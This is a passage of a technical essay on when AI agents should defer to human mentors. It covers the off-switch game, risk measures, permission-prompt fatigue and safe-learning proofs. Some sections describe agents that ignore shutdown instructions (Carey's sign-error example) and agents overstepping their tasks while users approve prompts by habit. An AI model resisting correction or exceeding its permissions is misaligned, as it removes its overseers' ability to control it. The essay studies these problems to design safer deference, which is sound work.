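The main objection to the value of information is that the agent calculates it from its own beliefs. Suppose the agent in the example is 99% sure of A, although A is right in only 70% of such cases. It will value a perfect answer at 0.1 units when the answer is really worth 3. If asking subtracts 0.5 units, the agent won't ask.

Advice may not help even if the agent loses nothing by asking for it. If the mentor who is right 80% of the time recommends B, the agent's probability for A falls only to 96%, so it still chooses A. Its choices are worth 7 units on average with or without the advice, whereas yielding control to this mentor would raise the average to 8. Yielding control can therefore be better than asking for advice when the agent is too confident to use the advice. But this agent would also calculate that yielding loses 1.9 units.

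### The off-switch game

The same dependence on the agent's beliefs appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known model of whether a machine will let people turn it off. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action has utility U for the human, and switching off has utility zero. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what U is. Waiting yields control to the human, whose decision is final.

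Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human allows the action exactly when it is good for them, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot's other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. They compare this result with the theorem that free information never has negative value.

Neth illustrates the game with an assistant that may book an expensive hotel. If the assistant thinks the booking's utility is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking has an expected utility of 10. Waiting for the user's approval has an expected utility of 18, because there is a 60% chance that the user approves, and approved bookings have an average utility of 30. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected utilities are 40 for booking and 40.5 for waiting. The assistant is now more confident that the booking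 is good and still waits, but the advantage of waiting has shrunk from 8 units to 0.5.

The advantage can disappear if the user sometimes gives the wrong answer. Neth finds that the confident assistant, with the range of −10 to 90, should book without asking once the probability of a wrong answer is above about 1.2%. For the unsure assistant, with the range of −40 to 60, the threshold is about 31%. If the user is wrong 5% of the time, the unsure assistant will therefore ask and the confident one won't. Neth points out that hearing the user's answer still can't hurt the confident assistant. At an error rate of 2%, however, it would book whatever the user replied.

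Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting gains more when the robot is less certain and when the human's approval tracks utility more closely. A robot that is certain of U will wait only for a human who never makes mistakes. This may be right for a self-driving car with a toddler as its passenger, but a robot that is certain and wrong would treat a competent adult in the same way.

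Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that even an uncertain agent can ignore correction. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A programming error in 10% of agents flips the sign of the θ term, so they value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. These agents don't know θ, but they prefer the risky action either way because they value it at either 2 or 54. No instruction can change their choice, including an instruction to shut down. If θ is 1, the risky action is actually worth −50. Uncertainty makes an answer valuable to an agent only if the agent thinks the answer might change what it does.

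### Wider priors, a floor on asking and outside calibration

One reply is to give the agent a wider prior, so that it starts out less certain. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulate robots that infer a human's preferences from the human's orders. Robots whose models leave out features the human cares about obey too rarely, and can do worse than robots that obey every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes robots obey more often, and they still eventually learn the right preferences. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few.

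Suppose the agent that is 99% sure of A allows a 20% chance that its reasoning is worthless, in which case the odds are even. Its confidence falls to 89%, and a perfect answer now looks worth 1.1 units, so it asks. But it would still see no value in an answer from the mentor who is right 80% of the time.

Wider priors also have a drawback, because an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants chooses worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions available. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers can find priors that favour deferring. Neth is sceptical, because specifying the right prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the preferences themselves, and the off-switch game was meant to avoid that problem.

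A second reply is to require the agent to consult the mentor in some cases, whatever value it calculates. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period, or obey with a probability that declines over time. Random checks would quickly expose the overconfident agent in the example. In 20 checks with perfect answers, it would expect to find 0.2 errors but would find about six. If it checked 5% of cases and lost 0.5 units per check, it would lose an average of 0.025 units per case.

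Carey proposes that a small, verified module carry out any shutdown instruction, whatever the agent believes. In the sign-error example, this lets the human achieve an average utility of 0.9, whereas no human strategy could achieve a positive average without the module. The module fails if the faulty agent can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks separate safety objectives above the task reward, so the agent can't trade them for better task performance.

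The third reply is to correct the agent's confidence from outside. If its designers know that it is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 99%, they can put 70% into the formula, and the mentors' answers again have the values in the table. Milli and colleagues test a version in which the robot checks itself against the human's orders. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to the same action. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and equally well when it wasn't.

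Each correction covers only the errors it can detect. Carey warns that an agent protected against some kinds of modelling error will still resist correction when it has others. An average of 70% can also include a group of cases in which the agent is nearly always wrong, and the corrected formula would still undervalue the mentor's answer in those cases.

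## Whether irreducible risk with high stakes is a reason to defer

Suppose, as before, that 9% of moved meetings go badly and nobody can tell in advance which ones. With a large contract at stake, the assistant's best action loses 1,800 units on average instead of 1.8. Deferring doesn't reduce this loss if the user reads the same email, believes the same 9% and can only accept or decline. The user will also lose 1,800 on average, plus c, the loss from asking.

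High stakes alone are not a reason to defer. The gain from handing over is sI + kR, where s and k are the shares of irreducible loss I and reducible loss R that the mentor would remove. If every loss becomes a thousand times larger, so does this gain, while c stays much the same. High stakes can therefore make a small advantage worth using, but a mentor with no advantage provides no gain, whether the stakes are 1.8 units or 1,800. The off-switch game is consistent with this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the human in the game knows the utility of the action and the robot doesn't, so the human has an advantage.

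Anyone who wants the agent to defer on a grave but irreducible risk therefore has to say what the mentor would add. We can test possible answers on an agent with two options. The risky action has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units and otherwise loses nothing. The safe action always loses 12 units.

### Wider options and consent

The mentor may be able to stop the process or limit the damage. If the mentor can spend 4 units on a backup that cuts the possible loss from 1,000 to 300, the expected loss falls from 10 units to 7, including the cost of the backup. The agent should then defer if asking costs less than 3 units, even though the mentor can't predict the outcome any better. If the losses and the cost of the backup were a hundred times smaller, the gain would be only 0.03. This is a sound reason to defer, but it no longer applies if the designer lets the agent make the backup itself.

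Consent is harder to build into the agent. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. A planner could avoid the harm by choosing a milder treatment for everyone. Rigter suggests it might be better still to let each patient choose based on their own outlook on the risks.

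However, the agent arguably needs consent for the risky action but not for the safe one. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. Consent also covers only the people who give it, so a passenger can accept a risk of injury for themselves but not for a cyclist in the next lane.

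### How much risk is acceptable

The mentor may also know how much weight to give bad outcomes. An agent that minimises expected loss will choose the risky action, because its expected loss is 10 rather than 12. A *risk measure* is any rule that turns the range of possible losses into one number, and a *risk-averse* measure gives extra weight to the larger losses.

The *value at risk* at 5% is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed no more than 5% of the time. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the worst share τ of outcomes:

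CVaR_τ(L) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ VaR_u(L) du

where VaR_u is the value at risk at u. For the risky action, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% that lose 1,000 units and another 4% that lose nothing, so their average is 200.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) lists several alternatives. Entropic risk is (1/β) log E[exp(βL)], which weights large losses more heavily as β rises. The mean-variance criterion adds half the variance to the expected loss. Each figure below is the certain loss that someone using the measure would consider as bad as taking the action.

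| Measure | Risky action | Safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 12 | Risky |
| Value at risk, 5% | 0 | 12 | Risky |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 20 | 12 | Safe |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 200 | 12 | Safe |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.0001 | 10.5 | 12 | Risky |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.001 | 17 | 12 | Safe |
| Mean-variance | 4,960 | 12 | Safe |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 12 | Safe |

Value at risk doesn't reflect the danger, because the loss happens less than 5% of the time. Under CVaR, the safe action ranks higher whenever the average covers less than about the worst 83% of outcomes, so even mild caution is enough to favor it. A risk-averse agent can choose the safe action without a mentor.

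Deferring helps when the agent doesn't know which measure its *principal*, the person it acts for, would want it to use. Suppose the principal is equally likely to care about expected loss or about the worst 5% of outcomes. Wrongly choosing the safe action loses 2 units by the first measure, and wrongly choosing the risky one loses 188 by the second. If it can't ask, the agent should choose the safe action. Asking first would save it 1 unit on average, and the average saving stays below 2 units whatever odds the agent gives the two measures.

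If the safe action loses 150 units instead of 12, asking the same question is worth 25 units, because either mistake would mean a large loss. The case for asking is therefore strongest when the possible loss is grave and avoiding it also requires a large sacrifice. Asking can't reduce the risk, but it can reduce uncertainty about the principal's attitude, and one answer may settle many later decisions.

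The agent can't safely guess a person's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who had people choose between safer and riskier lotteries as the odds changed. Depending on the condition, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% were neutral and 6–15% sought risk. How the question is asked also matters. People facing hypothetical lotteries underestimated how cautious they would be with real money, but a survey of 22,000 Germans found that asking people how willing they are to take risks was a fairly reliable guide.

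When the agent can't ask, Buchak would have it assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains, so it already assumes a good deal of risk aversion. They also note that the principal's attitude isn't always decisive. A self-driving car isn't entitled to go 30 miles an hour over the limit just because its passenger likes to, so asking the passenger wouldn't settle how the car should drive.

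A language-model agent that never asks still acts on some attitude to risk. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models that set auction prices without instructions behaved much like models told to be risk-averse. Telling models what attitude to take changes what they do, sometimes for the worse. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that models told to be risk-averse played much worse in a matching procedure whose rules gave risk-averse players no reason to play differently.

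The answer may also depend on how many decisions the principal is thinking about. If an operator's agents face this gamble 100,000 times independently, the average total in the worst 5% of cases is about 10.7 units per decision, which is less than 12. The operator could then prefer the risky action by the same measure that leads a single user to refuse it. In the Global Priorities Institute's summary of her talk *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that people's attitudes to small and large gambles are inconsistent, and that standard decision theory doesn't determine which of them should change. That leaves regulators with a dilemma about how risk-averse to make artificial agents, if at all.

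### Who should accept a grave gamble

Another argument for deferring applies even if the mentor decides no better than the agent. Thoma observes that self-driving cars, trading agents and nursebots make decisions that risk severe harm, yet lack the kind of agency that would make them morally responsible. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn of "responsibility gaps", in which nobody is accountable for the harm. If an accountable person should accept a grave gamble before anyone takes it, then taking it without permission carries a separate penalty, a. An agent with no other option should ask whenever a is greater than c, even if the mentor will take the same action at the same odds.

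This argument holds despite the opening objection, but it applies only in limited cases. When the safe action is available, the agent can avoid the penalty by choosing that action and losing 12 units. Asking and then taking the gamble loses 10 + c, so asking is worthwhile only if c is below 2.

An accountable person can also accept a class of risks in advance. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that users who make an informed choice from a menu of risk profiles take on some responsibility for the risks that follow. The agent would then need to ask only about risks outside the agreed class. Either way, the person has to understand what they are accepting, so clicking "approve" without reading isn't enough.

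### Risk that only looks irreducible

The agent's estimate of 1% may be wrong. The two actions would have equal expected losses if the true probability were 1.2%, and the agent would need nearly 7,000 past cases to tell 1% from 1.2% with reasonable confidence. Löhr and colleagues warn that errors in estimated probabilities are most likely in the tail, where CVaR is most sensitive to them.

Their remedy is a *credal set*, which contains every probability that the evidence leaves plausible. One way to build it is to keep each probability that explains the record at least α times as well as the best-fitting one. If the agent has seen 100 cases and no losses, its best estimate of the chance of a loss is zero. With α at 0.05, however, the credal set runs from zero to about 3%, and at 3% the risky action loses 30 units on average. About 250 cases without a loss would bring the top of the range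 below 1.2%.

Löhr and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated driving task. A short route crossed three hazardous cells and led to a crash in about 27% of drives, while a detour was longer but safe. An agent that minimised CVaR using only its best estimates took the short route as long as its data contained no crashes, because its estimated distribution then had no tail of crashes to avoid. An agent that used credal sets took the detour at every amount of data tested and never crashed, without needing a mentor. A mentor who knew the true crash rate could still help by telling the agent when a route it would otherwise avoid is safe, but that benefit would come from resolving reducible uncertainty.

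A mentor with side information can also foresee some outcomes that look random to the agent. If the mentor recognises three in ten of the cases in which the risky action would fail, and chooses the safe action in those, the expected loss falls from 10 units to about 7, a saving of about 3. If the stakes were a hundred times smaller, the same skill would save only 0.03 units. Researchers don't agree on what to call this kind of uncertainty. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) labels uncertainty from factors outside the agent's observations epistemic, although more data of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

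### How safe reinforcement learning treats the two kinds of risk

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions work. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to keep the agent from doing harm. In a review of 72 papers, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues separate risk that comes from chance in the environment from risk that comes from not having explored it. A robot that falls into a hole in a fully predictable world faced only the second kind, because it can avoid the hole once it knows where the hole is.

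According to *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019), researchers have typically handled ignorance and chance with different mechanisms. In one common division that Rigter describes, *robust* methods search for the policy with the best average result in the worst plausible model of the environment, while *risk-sensitive* methods minimise a risk measure. Robust methods guard against ignorance but do not account for chance within each model.

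Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use one utility function to make an agent averse either to chance or to not knowing which model is right. They apply it to the agent's actual return in the first case and to the expected return under each model in the second. They also define conditional value at risk (CVaR) over models, as the average of the expected returns under the worst ones. Rigter instead takes the CVaR of the total return for an agent that updates its beliefs as it acts, so that one measure covers both kinds of risk.

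The table shows these measures for the risky action in two situations. In one, the agent knows that the action fails 1% of the time. In the other, it thinks there is a 1% chance that the action always fails and a 99% chance that it never does.

| Measure of loss | Known 1% chance of failure | 1% belief that it always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR of the outcome, worst 5% | 200 | 200 |
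| CVaR over models, worst 5% | 10 | 200 |
| Expected loss in the worst model | 10 | 1,000 |

To make a single choice between its own actions, the agent may need only the second row, because losing 1,000 units is equally bad whatever the cause. But a mentor who knows the right model can remove the whole loss in the second situation and none of it in the first. An agent that relies on a measure combining the two kinds of risk can't tell which case to pass on to that mentor.

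*A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2023) argues that estimating the two uncertainties separately and then adding them makes exploring agents take excessive risks. Its combined measure did better than an additive one in two Atari games and a driving simulator. Designers of driving systems still use separate estimates. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), for example, CVaR selects the action and estimates of both uncertainties adjust the safety constraints.

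None of these policies is yet a deference rule. A risk-averse objective ranks the agent's own actions, and includes neither the mentor's performance nor the cost of asking. Rigter treats the question of when to request a human demonstration as a separate problem, with its own chapter. To decide between acting and deferring, the agent would have to apply the chosen risk measure ρ to both:

ρ(agent's loss) > ρ(mentor's loss + c)

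With this rule, risk aversion gives no reason to consult a mentor who faces the same gamble. As *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains, adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises most standard risk measures by that amount. If both would take the risky action, its CVaR is 200 when the agent acts and 200 + c when the mentor does. Deferring can even increase the risk. If a cautious agent would have chosen the safe action but defers to a mentor who minimises expected loss, it moves from a certain loss of 12 to a CVaR of 200 + c.

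### Delay, overload and approval by habit

A rule that defers on stakes alone also uses up the mentor's time. If the agent could ask only one question, it would ask about the gamble that nobody can improve instead of a routine decision with 50 units at stake. If the mentor were 20 percentage points more likely to get the routine decision right, asking about that one would have gained 10 units on average.

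Dangerous cases also tend to occur at the same time. In December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark signals as four-way stops, but occasionally ask a person to confirm the choice. The company said in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waiting was also risky, and a stakes-based rule that counts only the danger of proceeding would miss that risk.

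Frequent requests can also make the mentor less careful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to look closely.

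These rates can determine whether asking is worthwhile. Suppose 1% of prompts conceal a loss of 1,000 units, and refusing means a loss of 12. A reviewer who catches 17% of the concealed losses saves about 1.7 units per prompt. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the saving falls to 0.5. If each interruption means a loss of 1 unit, only the early prompts are worth sending, although the stakes are the same throughout.

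Incident reports also support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the effect.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft's approach is to escalate only actions that are uncertain or have a higher impact. But people who see fewer prompts don't necessarily pay closer attention to them. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote their own permission rules saw fewer prompts for actions that overstepped the agent's task, but approved more of them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in that group.

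What the agent asks about may matter as much as how often it asks. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan lets the user weigh a course of action before the agent commits to it, and presenting one may be a better time to ask whether a grave risk is acceptable than requesting permission for a single action.

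## Proofs for agents that can make irreparable mistakes

The rule T > M + c adds up losses across cases, so good decisions tomorrow can make up for a bad one today. But some mistakes can't be made up for, such as a fatal crash by a self-driving car.

Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting through each step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Its average score per step is 0.999 out of 1, which looks close to perfect. But its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

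0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and its chance of getting through 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

Ordinary learning guarantees limit *regret*, the gap between the mentor's performance and the agent's over a whole run. The limit is usually *sublinear*, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average per step falls to zero. An agent that makes about √T mistakes in T steps, such as 32 in 1,000 steps or 1,000 in a million, meets this standard. If each mistake has a 10% chance of being fatal, the agent has about a 3% chance of surviving the shorter run and almost none of surviving the longer one, even though it makes mistakes much less often. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore score an agent on the product of its survival chances at each step, and want its total regret to approach zero as runs get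 longer.

An agent can't reliably avoid irreparable mistakes by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't find out which is which without taking one. It has to get the information from someone else, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

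### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give such a rule for an idealised agent that considers many *world-models*. Each world-model is a complete hypothesis about the environment that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent starts with a probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule.

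At every step, the agent ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a fixed fraction β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy that does best in the worst of these models. If V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in model ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's *pessimistic value* is

Y = max over π of (min over ν of V(π, ν))

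To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model at random, according to the probabilities it gives them. It also draws a mentor-model, which is a hypothesis about how the mentor acts. It calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world, and defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

where Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly from between 0 and 2. Because of this noise, the agent defers more often when the mentor might do much better.

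Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route, worth 0.6, or a shortcut across a frozen pond. It gives a 90% probability to a model in which the ice holds and the shortcut is worth 0.9, and 10% to a model in which the ice breaks and the shortcut is worth nothing. The shortcut's expected value is 0.81, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross. With β at 95%, the robot considers both models. The shortcut is worth nothing in the worst case, so the robot takes its usual route. With β at 80%, it considers only the model in which the ice holds, so it crosses.

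Now suppose β is 95% and the robot is sure that its mentor would cross. In 90% of draws it gets the model with solid ice, so X is 0.9 and Y is 0.6. It then defers if Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. In the other draws X is zero and it doesn't defer, so its overall chance of deferring is 13.5%. If the mentor takes over and the ice holds, the robot can discard the other model and cross by itself next time. If the robot were sure that the mentor would take the usual route, X would never exceed 0.6 and the robot wouldn't defer.

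The condition Y = 0 holds when every policy is worth nothing in at least one plausible model. For example, a robot already out on the ice, with possible cracks in every direction, would be certain to hand over control.

### What the pessimistic agent can guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also surpass its mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

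Their safety result is about events that have never happened before. For any such event E, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it, rather than the mentor, is at most

(1 − β)/w

where w is the initial probability of one particular world-model. This model matches the true environment until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever.

The proof relies on the agent being unable to rule this model out. Until E happens, the model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no observation can change their relative probabilities. The true model's probability is also unlikely to fall far below its starting value. So if β is close enough to 1, the zero-reward model stays in the plausible set, and causing E is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent will choose another option, or defer if every option is worth nothing in the worst case.

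The mentor only has to avoid causing E. The designers don't have to describe it, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it as dangerous. But the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the probability below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model starts with a higher probability.

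The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that real rewards never fall below some positive amount. The safety result also requires that a program could detect E within the computing limits that define the set of world-models. The performance results don't establish how long the agent will take to catch up with the mentor. The agent is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models, because it has to weigh every hypothesis and plan against the worst one.

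### A threshold on the agent's own prospects

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a fixed threshold instead of the comparison. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It defers to a mentor whenever its best policy has an expected value of −1 or less.

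If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, and no other outcome is worth more than 1, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. It must therefore yield once p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L is 999. The agent also yields at random so that it can learn from its mentors. The chance that it starts yielding at random is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

The number of steps at which this agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). The agent will never be the first to cause a catastrophe that a short enough program could recognise, although each extra bit in that program doubles the L required. The same caution prevents it from achieving anything good and simple to describe that its mentors never have.

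This agent is not computable either, so any real system could only approximate it. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) works out when an approximation would defer at the same moments as the ideal agent. Let b be a bound on the error in the learned model's probabilities, for any policy the agent considers. If planning is exact, the two agents are certain to agree only when the ideal value is more than (L + 1)b from the threshold. With L at 999 and b at 0.001, that margin is 1, so they may disagree whenever the ideal value is between −2 and 0.

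A model with a small average error in training can still be badly wrong about situations that were rare in training, which is where a deference rule matters most. Suwandi adds that deferring at the same moments as the ideal agent isn't enough to make its approximation safe. In one example, neither agent defers, but they choose different actions, and in one of the two possible worlds the ideal agent always succeeds while its approximation always fails.

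### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid Bayesian world-models altogether. In each round, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action by the mentor's own policy. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes it, since in practice people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. Let mₜ be the payoff from the mentor's action in round t and aₜ the payoff from the agent's. Regret is then

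R = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T)

The aim is for both R and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as T grows.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, any agent whose share of questions to its mentor falls to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. The agent cannot infer the safe action in one section from what it knows about the others.

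Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections never get a question, so the agent can only guess in them. It will guess wrong in about 450,000 rounds. If a wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

To do better, the agent has to be able to learn from similar cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe as the right action for a similar input. Formally, if μ(x, y) is the payoff from action y on input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action on x, then

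|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant K. If K is 0.1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, reusing the mentor's answer adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The condition depends on how the inputs are described. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a description that treats the two sizes as close together may break the condition.

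The algorithm asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds, and uses the answers to learn which candidate policies agree with the mentor. It also asks when the input is unfamiliar. To check this, it finds the most similar stored input for which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. If that input is too far from the current one, it asks and stores the answer.

The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each departure can add. When each input is described by a single number and there are a million rounds, the algorithm asks the mentor in a random 10% of rounds and whenever the nearest matching input is more than 0.0001 away. If K is 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01.

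These guarantees require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too hard to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when one policy in the class is always right. Some simple classes don't meet this condition. For example, if a doctor operates on every spot above some unknown size, an adversary can force mistakes without limit by choosing spots in the size range that is still in doubt.

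The alternative is a finite *VC dimension* together with *smoothed* inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. For the doctor's rule, it is one. Inputs are smoothed if the adversary can choose only the distribution they are drawn from, and can't concentrate it too much in a small region. For example, an input might have at most a 10% chance of falling in a region that covers 1% of the possibilities.

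When n numbers describe each input, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million rounds and ten numbers, the bounds are about 0.5 for regret and 72% of rounds for questions. The bound on the share of questions would take 10⁴² rounds to fall to 10%. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become both safe and self-sufficient, but it gives little reason to be confident about any real system with complicated inputs.

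### Mistakes that change what happens next

In the 2024 model, avoiding catastrophe is the agent's only goal. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments where an action can make better states permanently unreachable.

Plaut and colleagues start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore has very large regret. Cohen and Hutter's performance result compares the two policies from the state the agent has reached. An agent already in Hell would satisfy this result, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and Hutter protect against Hell with a separate result about unprecedented events.

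The proof for the new setting splits regret into two parts, using the actions the mentor would have taken in the agent's states. One part measures how much worse the agent's actions were than those actions, and the other measures how much worse the agent's states were than the ones the mentor would have reached. If an algorithm's total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most R, its regret for reward is at most (T + 1)R. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough therefore also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any changes to the algorithm.

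The bounds on regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which the paper describes as only barely sublinear when n is large. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between states perfectly. That is similar to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

### What each rule depends on

| Rule | When the agent hands over | What it uses about the mentor |
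|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor's value in a sampled world beats the agent's worst-case value by a random margin, or the worst-case value is zero | A model of how the mentor acts |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The agent's expected value is −1 or less, or at random | Nothing when deciding whether to defer |
| Plaut and colleagues | The mentor has not chosen the proposed action in a similar case, or at random | The mentor's earlier answers |

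None of these rules requires an estimate of how much uncertainty is reducible, although ignorance affects all of them. Like the robust methods in safe reinforcement learning, Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the worst case across models but not across chance outcomes within each model, so it is more cautious about ignorance than about chance.

Plaut and colleagues' rule treats an input's distance from earlier inputs as a sign that the agent is ignorant. An assistant following it would defer to the user, its mentor, on the first email from a new client, even if the user took over the account yesterday and knows nothing about the client either. The rule doesn't depend on whether the mentor knows more than the agent.

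Cohen and Hutter's rule does compare the agent with the mentor, but it uses a sampled world for the mentor and the worst one for the agent. The robot at the pond may therefore defer to a mentor who knows no more about the ice but is more willing to take the risk. If the ice then breaks, the safety theorem still holds, because the mentor caused the accident.

### Risks that the mentor also takes

Regret against a mentor has a similar blind spot. Suppose that nothing anyone does can change a probability rₜ of catastrophe in round t. The mentor's payoff is then (1 − rₜ)mₜ and the agent's is (1 − rₜ)aₜ, where mₜ and aₜ now leave out the shared risk. The regret becomes

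R = Π(1 − rₜ) × (Πmₜ − Πaₜ)

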